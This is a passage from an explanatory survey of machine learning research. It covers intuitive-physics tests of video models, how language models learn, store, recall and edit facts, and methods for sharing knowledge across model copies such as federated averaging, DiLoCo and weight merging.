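the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted summary and the real one. Here f is the network that makes summaries, f̄ is a slowly updated copy of it, and p is the predictor. This encourages the model to represent what it can predict and ignore details that it cannot. To measure surprise, the researchers show it the start of a video and calculate the same difference for what follows.

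V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys test, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. A model that predicted pixels and two language models that accept video did little better than untrained networks. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a system can learn intuitive physics without hardwired core knowledge. But they chose the number of past frames that gave each model its best score on each property, so the percentages are best-case figures. On solidity and collisions, a smaller V-JEPA was not reliably better than an untrained network. Both properties depend on how objects interact, which PLATO's design represents explicitly. But PLATO's solidity score comes from a different test, so the two models are not directly comparable.

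V-JEPA's success did not extend to harder scenes. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduced more complex virtual environments and found that most models performed at chance, while people were almost perfect. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) used this test to see whether training on video from a child's point of view would help. V-JEPA scored 50% after training on 472 hours of video from children's head cameras, and 54% after training on 128 hours of online tutorials. A larger successor, V-JEPA 2, scored only 52% despite training on more than 1.7 million hours, compared with 96% for people. Su and colleagues suggest that models may also need a record of the learner's own movements. They did not test a model with built-in objects, so these failures do not show that PLATO's approach would have worked.

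Such models do better when nothing is hidden and the test covers only a moment. Aw and colleagues report that V-JEPA 2 came close to 100% on most parts of their test of hands moving objects. When they trained it on children's videos, it fell well short of that, but their Zero-shot World Model did not. *LeWorldModel* (2026) also reports that its model's surprise rose when objects suddenly changed place in three simple simulated environments.

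A model may give a correct answer without having detected the impossible event. Su and colleagues found that surprise rose and fell in much the same way in possible and impossible videos, so a little noise could determine which had the higher average. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) proposes checking whether the prediction error is concentrated at the place and time of the violation.

Another option is to put the concept into the training data. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) introduces a large collection of three-dimensional scenes, modelled on psychologists' experiments, to teach object permanence and solidity. This is the kind of relocated design Brooks described, because the network has no built-in concept of objects but people have designed its experience around them.

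### Which kind of knowledge to build in

The case is strongest for building in a good learning rule and a broadly useful architecture. Trained on the same children's videos, the Zero-shot World Model learned physics that V-JEPA 2 did not, because the two models differ in how they learn and in how researchers extract their predictions. Tree search also remained useful after DeepMind stopped training its programs on human games and stopped giving them the rules to use in look-ahead.

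Of the things that could be built in before learning starts, facts have the weakest evidence in their favor. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and played better than earlier versions that used them. MuZero matched AlphaZero even though its search wasn't given the rules. But both systems had almost unlimited practice. Engineers still have good reason to build in some facts when practice is scarce or a mistake could injure someone.

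The evidence on concepts is less clear. PLATO's results support building in objects when a learner has little data and must deal with unfamiliar situations, but the model received perfect object outlines, which a robot's camera would not supply. The results also provide little evidence about cause, agents or the other concepts on Marcus's list. A fairer test would give models with and without built-in objects the same raw video, then compare them on scenes as difficult as those in IntPhys 2.

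## How does knowledge learned from text compare with knowledge written by hand?

Nobody records which facts a language model learns from text, so researchers have had to find out by experiment when a model learns a fact and how long it retains it.

### How a fact enters the weights

Ordinary training text is hard to use for such experiments because nobody knows how often it states a given fact. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, avoided this problem by inventing facts, including the history of a "Zorgon-Calidus government" on Mars. They inserted passages about them into the pretraining of OLMo, an open model whose developers publish snapshots from partway through training. The model saw each passage ten times, 100 training steps apart, either in identical words or in a new paraphrase each time.

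Each exposure quickly raised the probability that the model gave to the right words in a test sentence, but the probability then fell as training moved on to other text. Over ten exposures the gains added up, because each new exposure came before the gain from the last had disappeared. A model can state a fact once enough of these gains have added up to make the right answer its most likely output.

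Chang and colleagues also measured the forgetting. If R is the share of the total gain that remains t steps after its last peak, then between steps t₁ and t₂

change in R ≈ −a × log(t₂/t₁).

The model therefore loses about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. In a snapshot from the middle of training, a was 0.25 after identical repetitions and 0.21 after paraphrases, for sentences taken word for word from the passages. Identical repetitions gave a bigger boost at first, but most of that advantage was gone by the end of the experiment. This may be one reason models do better when developers remove duplicates from the training text.

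If a fact turns up so rarely that each gain fades before the next exposure, longer training on the same mixture will not teach it. Chang and colleagues estimated this threshold by extending their forgetting curves, not by observing it directly. They also found that a model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure than one with 1 billion, but a snapshot trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one trained on 170 billion. Lenat had expected a machine to learn faster the more it knew. That did not happen here, although the invented facts about Mars may have had little connection to what the model already knew.

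A network has to learn how to look up facts before it can learn individual ones. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies. The models first learned which answers were common, such as the usual universities and employers. They then made almost no progress for a long time before learning who had studied where. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people in the data.

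During the plateau, the network was learning to draw on the person's name to produce the answer. A network's attention patterns determine how much it draws on each earlier word, and when the researchers gave a new network the patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared. Showing the network some people more often than others at the start of training shortened the plateau. This is a form of curriculum learning, which rarely works.

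Repeated exposures to a fact bring diminishing returns. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports that accuracy on invented facts in natural training text rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 100 to 1,000 exposures would help about as much as going from 10 to 100.

### How much fits in a model

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a network on biographies of up to 20 million invented people to measure how many facts it could hold. They chose each attribute at random, so they knew exactly how much information it carried. A birth date picked from 67,200 possibilities carries log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits. Adding a birth city, university, subject and employer brings the total to about 47 bits per person, not counting the name.

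Models of many sizes and several designs stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures. At the higher rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li think is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

A higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, comes from Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, who trained models on random strings of tokens. Such strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. A string to which a model gives probability p can be compressed to about −log₂ p bits. The amount memorised is therefore

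bits needed without the model − bits needed with it.

As the researchers added more strings, this total rose until the model was full.

The two figures measure different things. Morris and colleagues count every bit that helps a model reproduce an exact sequence, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li count only facts. Their models saw those facts in varied wording, had to connect them with the right names, and also had to store sentence structure in the same weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the higher figure as a refinement of the lower one, but a model that stores 3.6 bits of random text per parameter would not necessarily store that many bits of usable facts. The amount stored also depends on the training task. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), networks that had to memorise random labels stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

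Cyc contains roughly 30 million assertions. If each carries 100 bits, together they carry 3 billion bits. At 2 bits per parameter, they would fit in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a laptop. If each assertion were a 15-word sentence, showing the model every one 1,000 times would take 450 billion words, a small fraction of the text used to train Llama 3.

The estimate depends on favourable conditions. With only 100 exposures per assertion, the model would need 3 billion parameters. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge from 100 exposures as they did without it. When each useful passage started with a marker, similar to the name of its source website, they stored about half as much. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites a much more pessimistic estimate, that memorising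 every fact in the public knowledge base Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data. A model that could repeat all of Cyc's rules might still be unable to chain six of them together to work out that a parent is smiling.

### Stored but out of reach

Knowledge learned from text has a clear advantage in coverage. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the passage that led up to it. By this standard, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. Nobody had to choose those facts or translate them into logic, as Cyc's staff did for four decades. But Wikipedia is widely used as training data, so the result is weak evidence about facts that appear in only a few obscure documents.

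The models had more trouble recalling facts than storing them. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as known only if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them in reverse. Without time to reason before answering, the same leading models failed this test on 25–33% of the facts. When models reasoned first, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Leading models had stored nearly as many rare facts as popular ones, but their recall of rare facts was often more than 25 percentage points lower.

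Language models recognise a fact more easily than they recall it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts. The models learned to confirm a correct answer before they could produce it, and when trained on unrelated material, they kept the ability to confirm it longer than the ability to produce it. With a knowledge base, by contrast, a program that can check an entry can also retrieve it, although it may miss the entry if the query uses different words.

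### The reversal curse

The best-known inconsistency in learned knowledge is the reversal curse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each. The model produced the right description 50% of the time when given the name. It scored 0% when given the description and asked for the name, and the right name was no more probable than a random one. For facts learned with the description first, it scored 96.7% when given the description and 0.1% when given the name.

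GPT-4 had similar trouble with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Given the parents it had named, it could identify the celebrity child only 33% of the time. Part of this gap might come from training to protect people's privacy, but Llama models without such training also showed a gap.

This happens because training on "A is B" rewards the network for predicting B after A, but never for predicting A after B. GPT-4 had no difficulty with the reverse question when the statement was in its current input, because the model can use both halves of the statement while it answers. A knowledge base can answer both questions with just one entry for "mother of" and one rule that "child of" is the reverse relation.

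Researchers have since found several remedies, most of which involve training the model on the missing direction. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, leaving names intact. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that the failure largely vanished when training included both orders. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified network, training in only one direction leaves the right reverse answer no more likely than a wrong one.

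These remedies may not teach a model a single fact that it can use in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared ordinary training with methods that hide words and ask the model to restore them. On reversed questions about invented celebrities, models with ordinary training still scored near 0%, while those trained with the two hidden-word methods scored 86.4% and 45.0%. Both of those scores fell to 0% if training never hid the name that the reversed question would ask for. Inside the networks, a fact and its reverse looked no more closely related than many pairs of different facts. The models seem to have stored each fact twice, though the test could have missed a more complicated link between the two versions.

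Calderon and colleagues see the reversal curse in leading models as a failure of recall, because these models had no special difficulty with reverse questions when they could choose from a list. But a list that includes "Tom Cruise" may let the model start from his name and recall his mother, which is the direction it already knows. Choosing correctly is therefore weak evidence that the model has stored the reverse fact.

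### Changing one fact

An editor can trace a wrong assertion in Cyc to its source and replace it. But a language model has no record of which documents taught it a fact, and it may make up a source if a user asks for one. Lenat and Marcus describe a doctor who asked ChatGPT for a reference and received a convincing title for a nonexistent article, attributed to a real medical journal and real contributors.

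Training on a correction can also leave the old answer behind. Davidson and colleagues taught their models an invented fact, then changed the answer in every training sentence. The models gave the new answer to an open question, but when asked whether each answer was right, they agreed with both. The new sentences didn't include a statement that the old answer was wrong, and real news reports often don't either. Adding facts about new people can do wider damage. Zucchet and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on such facts quickly corrupted what it had already learned about other people.

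Knowledge editing aims to change a chosen fact and leave everything else alone. MEMIT, a popular method, calculates a change to a few layers so that the network produces a new answer when its input mentions a given subject. Researchers usually check whether the network gives the new answer, whether it still does when the question is reworded, and whether its answers about similar subjects stay the same.

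An editor can pass all three checks and still harm the model. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from*, made 1,000 edits to a model with 7 billion parameters, then asked it about unedited facts. Each question came with a passage that might contradict what the model remembered, and he measured whether the model favoured its memory or the passage. In the gentlest version, the edited model scored exactly as before on a broad multiple-choice exam but was much worse at judging which passages to believe. Among the quarter of decisions it was most confident about, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. Random weight changes of about the same size did almost no harm.

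Anand then gave the model three documents with each question: one correct, one out of date and one deliberately misleading. Accuracy fell from 59.2% before editing to 47.1% after the gentle edits and 45.4% after MEMIT. Few real searches would return such an unreliable mixture. The gentle edits had also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, so its exam score understated the damage. Still, random damage that made its predictions nearly as bad, and also ruined its exam score, did less harm to its ability to weigh conflicting documents.

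In three of the five combinations of model and method that Anand tried, the exam score dropped to the level of guessing, even though every edit passed the standard check. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that every weight-editing method it tested eventually got worse as edits accumulated.

Newer methods may hold up better. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) reports that its method preserved nearly all of a model's general abilities after 10,000 simultaneous edits, whereas MEMIT and another popular editor caused serious damage after a few thousand. The tests of those abilities covered mathematics, sentiment and simple inference, and would not reveal the loss of judgement that Anand found. Changing one fact in a model's weights is still far riskier than changing one line in a knowledge base.

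### When the answer is unknown

A logic program that cannot find an answer can report that its search failed. Lenat and Marcus want any trustworthy system to distinguish between being unable to conclude that something is true and concluding that it is false. A language model produces likely words whether or not it has learned the relevant fact, so it needs another way to detect when it should decline to answer.

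Learning facts can make a model more likely to guess. Zucchet and colleagues found that as soon as their models began to learn facts about individuals, they became overconfident about people who were not in their training data. The models had learned that a name goes with a particular university, so they chose one for unfamiliar names too.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of knowledge in many fields, scores wrong answers separately from refusals to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. GPT-5 failed on 61% of questions, so it gave wrong answers to about 49% of the whole test. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it gave wrong answers to only about 22% of the test.

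Questions that contain a false assumption are especially hard. In *HalluScore* (2026), a set of Arabic questions designed to provoke errors, about 36% of Claude Sonnet's answers and more than 80% of those from OpenAI's o3 contained factual errors. These figures are not error rates for everyday use, because both tests used deliberately difficult questions and developers have since replaced most of the models tested.

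### Bringing explicit knowledge back

Many current systems keep some of their knowledge outside the weights, in a form that people can read. The most common method is retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. This gives the model access to rare or recent facts, and users can check the documents behind an answer. An editor can correct a fact by changing the document. Unlike Cyc, the model can use ordinary prose that nobody has translated into logic.

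Looking up stored knowledge also works for individual corrections. *UniEdit* (2025) compared knowledge editors over long series of edits and found that the two most robust, GRACE and SERAC, both look up stored corrections. GRACE stayed almost unchanged after many edits, but it often failed to find the right correction when a question was worded differently. SERAC learns which questions a correction applies to, and it handled reworded questions better.

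Retrieval works only if the model uses the retrieved documents well. Even before editing, Anand's model was wrong about 40% of the time when its three documents disagreed. A model may also invent answers that the documents don't contain. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.3% on answering from long documents, but when asked about people or things that did not exist, it invented answers 30.4% of the time. Most models invented more as the documents grew longer.

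Knowledge can also move in the other direction, from a model's weights into a readable store. GPTKB, a project by Yujia Hu, Simon Razniewski and colleagues, prompts a language model for facts about one subject, then repeats this for every new subject the answers mention. It extracted more than 100 million assertions about 2.9 million subjects from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. This avoids the cost that held Cyc back, and it lets researchers search a model's assertions for gaps and contradictions. But the model's errors carry over into the knowledge base, and the model is the only source for each assertion.

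Formal provers address the reliability of reasoning by having a small program check a model's proofs. The model writes a proof in a language such as Lean, and the program rejects any step that does not follow from the ones before. AlphaProof works this way. The model suggests promising steps, which logic programs have always struggled to find quickly. However, a proof can pass the check even if the formal statement does not match the intended claim, and few everyday claims are precise enough to prove.

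Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2026), in *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience*, apply a similar division of labour to planning. Given a package to send to another city, for example, a language model proposes driving it to the airport, flying it to that city and driving it to the address. A symbolic program checks that each action is possible and that the package arrives, and the system then saves the procedure as an explicit method. In two of the four test settings, the system could solve medium and large problems within its limit of 30 queries to the language model only if it had first practised on small problems and saved methods it could reuse. People still had to describe the actions and tasks in formal terms, which is easier to do for package delivery than for common-sense knowledge.

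Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, often work from written instructions instead. Anthropic introduced one version, called skills, in 2025. Each skill is a folder containing a text file of instructions and sometimes programs to run. The agent first sees a short description of each skill and opens the full file when a task requires it. A company can write a skill that explains how it formats its reports, and can later change the procedure by editing a sentence, with no risk to the model's other knowledge. Other agents can use the same file.

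Skill files reverse the order of Lenat's plan, because the machine learns to read first and people write down knowledge for it afterwards. These people can write in plain English and leave out what is obvious. However, no inference engine makes the agent follow the instructions, so two runs of the same agent may interpret a vague sentence differently, and an agent may overlook a rule that Cyc would have applied every time.

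## How do copies of one model share what they learn?

Any agent that can read a skill file can use it, but what a network learns in training is stored in its weights, which only another copy of the same network can use directly. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped develop the training methods behind modern neural networks, thinks that being able to share knowledge between copies gives digital systems a large advantage over people.

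### Why a brain's knowledge dies with it

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton contrasts two ways to build a machine that learns. In the digital approach, any suitable hardware follows the same instructions in the same way. This takes precise manufacturing and a lot of energy, but it lets an engineer copy a trained network's weights to another machine and get the same model. Hinton calls such a network immortal because its knowledge survives if the first machine burns out.

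The alternative is low-power analog hardware, in which physical quantities such as voltages stand for numbers. No two analog chips behave exactly alike. A learning procedure could take advantage of one chip's quirks, but the resulting weights would suit only that chip, and the knowledge would be lost when the chip failed. Hinton calls this mortal computation. Brains have the same limitation, because the strength of a connection is useful only among the neurons it developed with. According to *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023), engineers would give up the ability to copy a program to millions of devices but could save a great deal of energy.

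A mortal machine can still pass on its knowledge if a newer one learns to imitate its outputs. Hinton compares this to education, which he calls "a slow and painful process". *Hinton* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong by "the gears to ascension", suggests that copying could be easier, because a scanner could read out much of an analog chip's state and imitation could then correct the inexact copy. The post offers no experiment to support this.

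CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), a summary of a lecture Hinton gave that May, describes how copies of one model can look at different data and share what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights. Hinton thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

### Sixteen hundred years of talking

A rough calculation shows how slow speech is by comparison. Under favourable conditions, a network can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters could hold 2 trillion bits. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, found that languages convey about 39 bits a second on average. At that rate,

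2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 39 ≈ 51 billion seconds,

or some 1,600 years of talking without a pause. If each weight takes up 16 bits of storage, the model's file contains 16 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 billion bits a second could copy it in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

The comparison is only rough, because the 39 bits a second include choices of wording as well as facts. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019) used recordings of people reading short texts aloud in 17 languages, and multiplied the number of syllables per second by how hard each syllable was to predict from the one before. At 39 bits a second, the roughly 47 bits of fact in each of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies would take just over a second to say, but nobody could read out a name, birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer that fast.

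Other simplifications make the figure too high. Two bits per parameter is the capacity, and a real model may hold much less. A human listener already knows some of the material, can infer more from what the speaker says, and can learn from pictures and practice. But even if the estimate were ten times too high, the lesson would last 160 years.

Copying weights is fast, but unlike speech, it replaces whatever the receiving network had learned. Suppose one household robot has learned to handle cups and an identical robot has learned to handle tools. Copying the first robot's weights into the second would erase what the second had learned about tools. To combine their knowledge, the manufacturer needs some form of averaging.

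### Averaging at every step

In the standard way of training a large model on many machines, each machine holds a copy of the same weights and reads different examples. It calculates the gradient, a list showing how the error would change if each weight rose slightly. The machines average their gradients, and every copy makes the same change:

new w = old w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_M)/M,

where M is the number of copies, g₁ is the first copy's gradient for weight w, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose a weight is 1.0 and η is 0.5. If one copy's gradient is 0.4 and the other's is −0.2, the average is 0.1 and both copies move the weight to 0.95.

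The copies are identical after every step. If each processes the same number of examples, the result is the same as if one machine had processed them all, apart from rounding. This is the most complete kind of sharing. However, each copy has to exchange a number for every weight at every step, and one slow or broken machine can hold up all the others.

### Federated averaging

Phones have too little bandwidth for this, and their owners may not want to upload private messages. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed a method called federated averaging. A server sends the current model to a random selection of phones. Each phone trains its copy for a while on its own data and returns the changed weights, and the server combines them:

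w = (n₁/n) × w₁ + (n₂/n) × w₂ + …,

where n₁ is the number of examples on the first phone and n is the total for all the selected phones. If one phone has 300 examples and sets a weight to 0.8, while another has 100 examples and sets it to 0.4, the new value is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. The server then starts another round with the new model.

McMahan and colleagues at Google simulated this with posts by more than 500,000 users of a social network. The model predicted the next word from a vocabulary of 10,000. Federated averaging reached 10.5% accuracy in 35 rounds, compared with 820 rounds when each phone sent only a gradient.

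Federated averaging can help less when the phones hold different kinds of data. In a test of recognising handwritten digits, it needed as few as 18 rounds, compared with 626 for sending gradients, when each simulated phone had a random sample of the data. When most phones had examples of only two digits, the best setting needed 173 rounds, compared with 483 for sending gradients, and some settings needed more rounds than sending gradients did. Too much training between rounds can also stop the shared model from improving.

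Federated averaging keeps the original messages on the phones, but the updates can still reveal something about them. In a simple model with separate weights for each word, a gradient shows exactly which words the user typed. McMahan and colleagues suggested that cryptographic protection and added noise could help.

### Language models that rarely synchronise

Arthur Douillard and colleagues adapted the idea to language models in *DiLoCo* (2023), short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Each copy takes hundreds of ordinary training steps by itself. The copies then calculate the average change,

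Δ = old weights − average of the new weights,

and treat it as a gradient for the shared model. Subtracting Δ once would give a plain average. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, and this greatly improves the result.

In the main experiment, eight copies synchronised every 500 steps. The table gives their perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 15 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

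| Training method | Relative time | Relative data and computation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1 | 1 | 16.23 |
| Eight copies, averaged at every step | 1 | 8 | 15.30 |
| Eight copies, averaged every 500 steps (DiLoCo) | 1 | 8 | 15.02 |
| One copy, eight times as many steps | 8 | 8 | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did slightly better than averaging at every step, with 500 times less communication. A single copy that learned from the same amount of data in sequence, building on every earlier step, did a little better still, but took longer than the eight copies.

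*OpenDiLoCo* (2024) replicated the main result with a model of 150 million parameters and trained a model on machines in three countries at once. In its experiments, extra copies improved the final model but did not speed up early training as ordinary parallel training would. Synchronising too rarely can also make the model worse. In *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025), four copies trained with DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 33.33 when they synchronised every 128 steps, but a worse 35.99 when they synchronised every 512.

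DiLoCo's copies still had to wait for one another at each synchronisation. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) removes this requirement. A central program collects one fragment of the model at a time from whichever groups of chips are ready, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. The team, from Google, simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year on average, or one failure every 26 seconds across the system. With eight groups, the chips spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for the standard method. A model with 5 billion parameters averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 69.7 for the standard method. The method also matched ordinary training at 9 billion parameters, the largest size the team tested. The failures were simulated, and the real experiments used only thousands of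 chips.

In the largest test over the public internet, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026, *Covenant-72B*) trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight high-end Nvidia processors could contribute. Contributors synchronised every 30 steps. From each block of 4,096 parameter changes, a contributor sent only the 64 largest, using 12 bits for each position and 2 for each value. Changes too small to send accumulated locally and could be sent in a later round. By these figures, each upload was about 2 gigabytes, compared with 288 for all the changes at 32 bits each.

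Because anyone could participate, somebody could send useless or malicious updates. A checking program measured whether a sample of the updates reduced the model's error. It marked down contributors whose update reduced the error more on random data than on their assigned data, because they might have copied someone else's work. Before averaging the updates, the system scaled each one relative to the median size so that no single contributor could dominate.

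Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, while the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and Llama 2 scored 84.3%. INTELLECT-1, an earlier 10-billion-parameter model that approved contributors trained over the internet, scored 32.7% on MMLU. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in training data and methods, so these scores do not isolate the effect of averaging. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the comparison is not evidence that volunteers could train a leading model of 2026.

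The copies can also share what they learn without a central average. *SPICE* (2026) describes a method in which each copy exchanges a small selection of its weights with some of the others. When bandwidth was limited, sending fewer weights to more copies worked better than sending more weights to fewer copies.

### Robots that pool their experience

A fleet of robots can share what it learns by pooling records of experience instead of averaging weights. Each robot sends a central program a record of what it saw, what it did and whether it succeeded. The program trains one policy, the network that chooses a robot's actions, on all the records and sends the new weights to every robot.

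*Learning While Deploying* (2026) reports a trial with 16 two-armed robots on eight real tasks, including restocking groceries and jobs that took three to five minutes. The robots began with a pretrained policy, which improved through their own attempts and corrections from people. One shared policy eventually succeeded 95% of the time on average, with the largest gains on the long tasks.

This is good evidence that one policy can learn from a whole fleet. The 95% does not by itself show how much the sharing contributed, since the pretraining and the human corrections also helped. Researchers could measure the contribution of sharing by comparing the shared policy with robots that each learned only from their own attempts over the same period.

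*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) extends the approach to 96 robots without new demonstrations or corrections. Robots assigned to the same task share a policy, and the system records whether each attempt succeeded. Some robots may run an older version of the policy while others run a newer one, so the learning program has to filter the records and weight those it keeps.

### Why separately trained networks do not average

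In all the averaging methods above, the copies start each round from the same or nearly the same weights. McMahan and colleagues showed why this matters by training pairs of small networks on different samples of handwritten digits and averaging their weights. The averaged network had a much lower error on the full training set than either original when the two had started from the same random weights, but it did far worse than both when they had started from different ones.

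A network with two hidden units shows how this can happen. Let relu(x) be x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The network computes

relu(x) − relu(−x),

which always equals x. If x is 3, the first unit gives 3 and the second gives 0, so the output is 3. If x is −3, the first gives 0 and the second gives 3, which the network subtracts, so the output is −3.

Now swap the two units, together with their incoming and outgoing weights. The network computes the same function, because the order in which it adds the units' contributions makes no difference. But the average of the two versions is useless:

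| | Unit 1, input weight | Unit 1, output weight | Unit 2, input weight | Unit 2, output weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | x |
| Swapped | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | x |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both networks have learned exactly the same thing, but averaging their weights produces a network that outputs 0 for every input, because each weight in one network is averaged with a weight that has a different role in the other.

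Large networks have far more ways to arrange their units. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) calculate in *Git Re-Basin* that a network with three layers of 512 units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent arrangements, compared with about 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe. Random starting weights determine which arrangement a network ends up with, so two networks trained separately will almost never match unit for unit.

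### Realigning the units

The remedy in the small example is to swap the second network's units back before averaging. Ainsworth and colleagues developed ways to do this for larger networks. One runs both networks on the same inputs and pairs the units that respond most alike. Another needs no data and looks for the rearrangement π of network B that brings its weights closest to those of network A, minimising

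‖A − π(B)‖².

Finding the best rearrangement of all the layers at once is too hard to do exactly, so the program improves one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, and stops when no change helps. This takes seconds to a few minutes.

To test the result, the researchers gradually changed A's weights into those of the rearranged B and measured the error along the way. If L is the error, the barrier between the networks is

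the highest L on the path − the average L of the two ends.

A barrier of zero means the networks can be blended in any proportion without raising the error above this average. Realignment removed the barrier for networks trained on handwritten digits and for wide networks that classified small colour photographs. On ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection of photographs, it reduced the barrier by 67%. Barriers also remained between narrow networks.

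Ainsworth and colleagues then tested whether two networks could combine different knowledge. They trained one network mostly on photographs from the first 50 of 100 categories and the other mostly on photographs from the rest, then realigned and merged them. By one measure of error, the merged network did better on the combined data than either original, but it was not more accurate than both. Merging after realignment can therefore combine some of what separately trained networks learned, but it worked less well than training one network on all the data at once.

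To merge more than two networks, the original method rearranges each one to match the average of the others, but that average may be a bad network if the others are not yet aligned. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) proposes merging in pairs instead, so that eight networks become four, then two, then one.

### Merging models with a common base

Realignment is often unnecessary for models fine-tuned from the same base, because they inherit the same arrangement of units and fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly.

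Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, took advantage of this by fine-tuning CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, 72 times with different settings. The best version classified 80.38% of ImageNet photographs correctly. A single model made by averaging all 72 scored 79.97%, because a few poor versions can lower the average's accuracy. They then started with the best version and added others in order of accuracy, keeping each one only if the average did not get worse on a separate set of photographs. This "soup" scored 81.03%. Running all 72 models and combining their answers scored 81.19%, but would take 72 times as much computation for every photograph. With a larger base model, the soup scored 90.94%, compared with 90.78% for the best single version.

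Wortsman and colleagues explain this by comparing the error to the height of a landscape, where each set of weights is a location. Pretraining takes a model into a broad basin where the error is low. Fine-tuned versions usually stay in that basin, so the points between them also have low error, and some have lower error than any of the versions. Separately trained networks may be in different basins, with high ground between them. Fine-tuning with very large training steps can also take a model out of the basin it shared with the other versions.

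The 72 models all learned the same task from the same photographs, so soups show that averaging can improve a skill more than they show that it can combine different ones. Task arithmetic addresses the second aim. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues define a task vector as the change that fine-tuning makes to every weight:

τ = fine-tuned weights − base weights.

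Adding the task vectors for two tasks to the base model gives

new weights = base weights + λ(τ₁ + τ₂),

where λ adjusts the size of the change. Suppose a weight is 0.5 in the base model of a household robot, 0.7 after training on cups and 0.4 after training on tools. The two changes are 0.2 and −0.1, so with λ = 1 the new value is 0.6. Ilharco and colleagues found that such a sum could produce a model that was good at all the tasks. Subtracting a task vector can weaken a skill or an unwanted behaviour.

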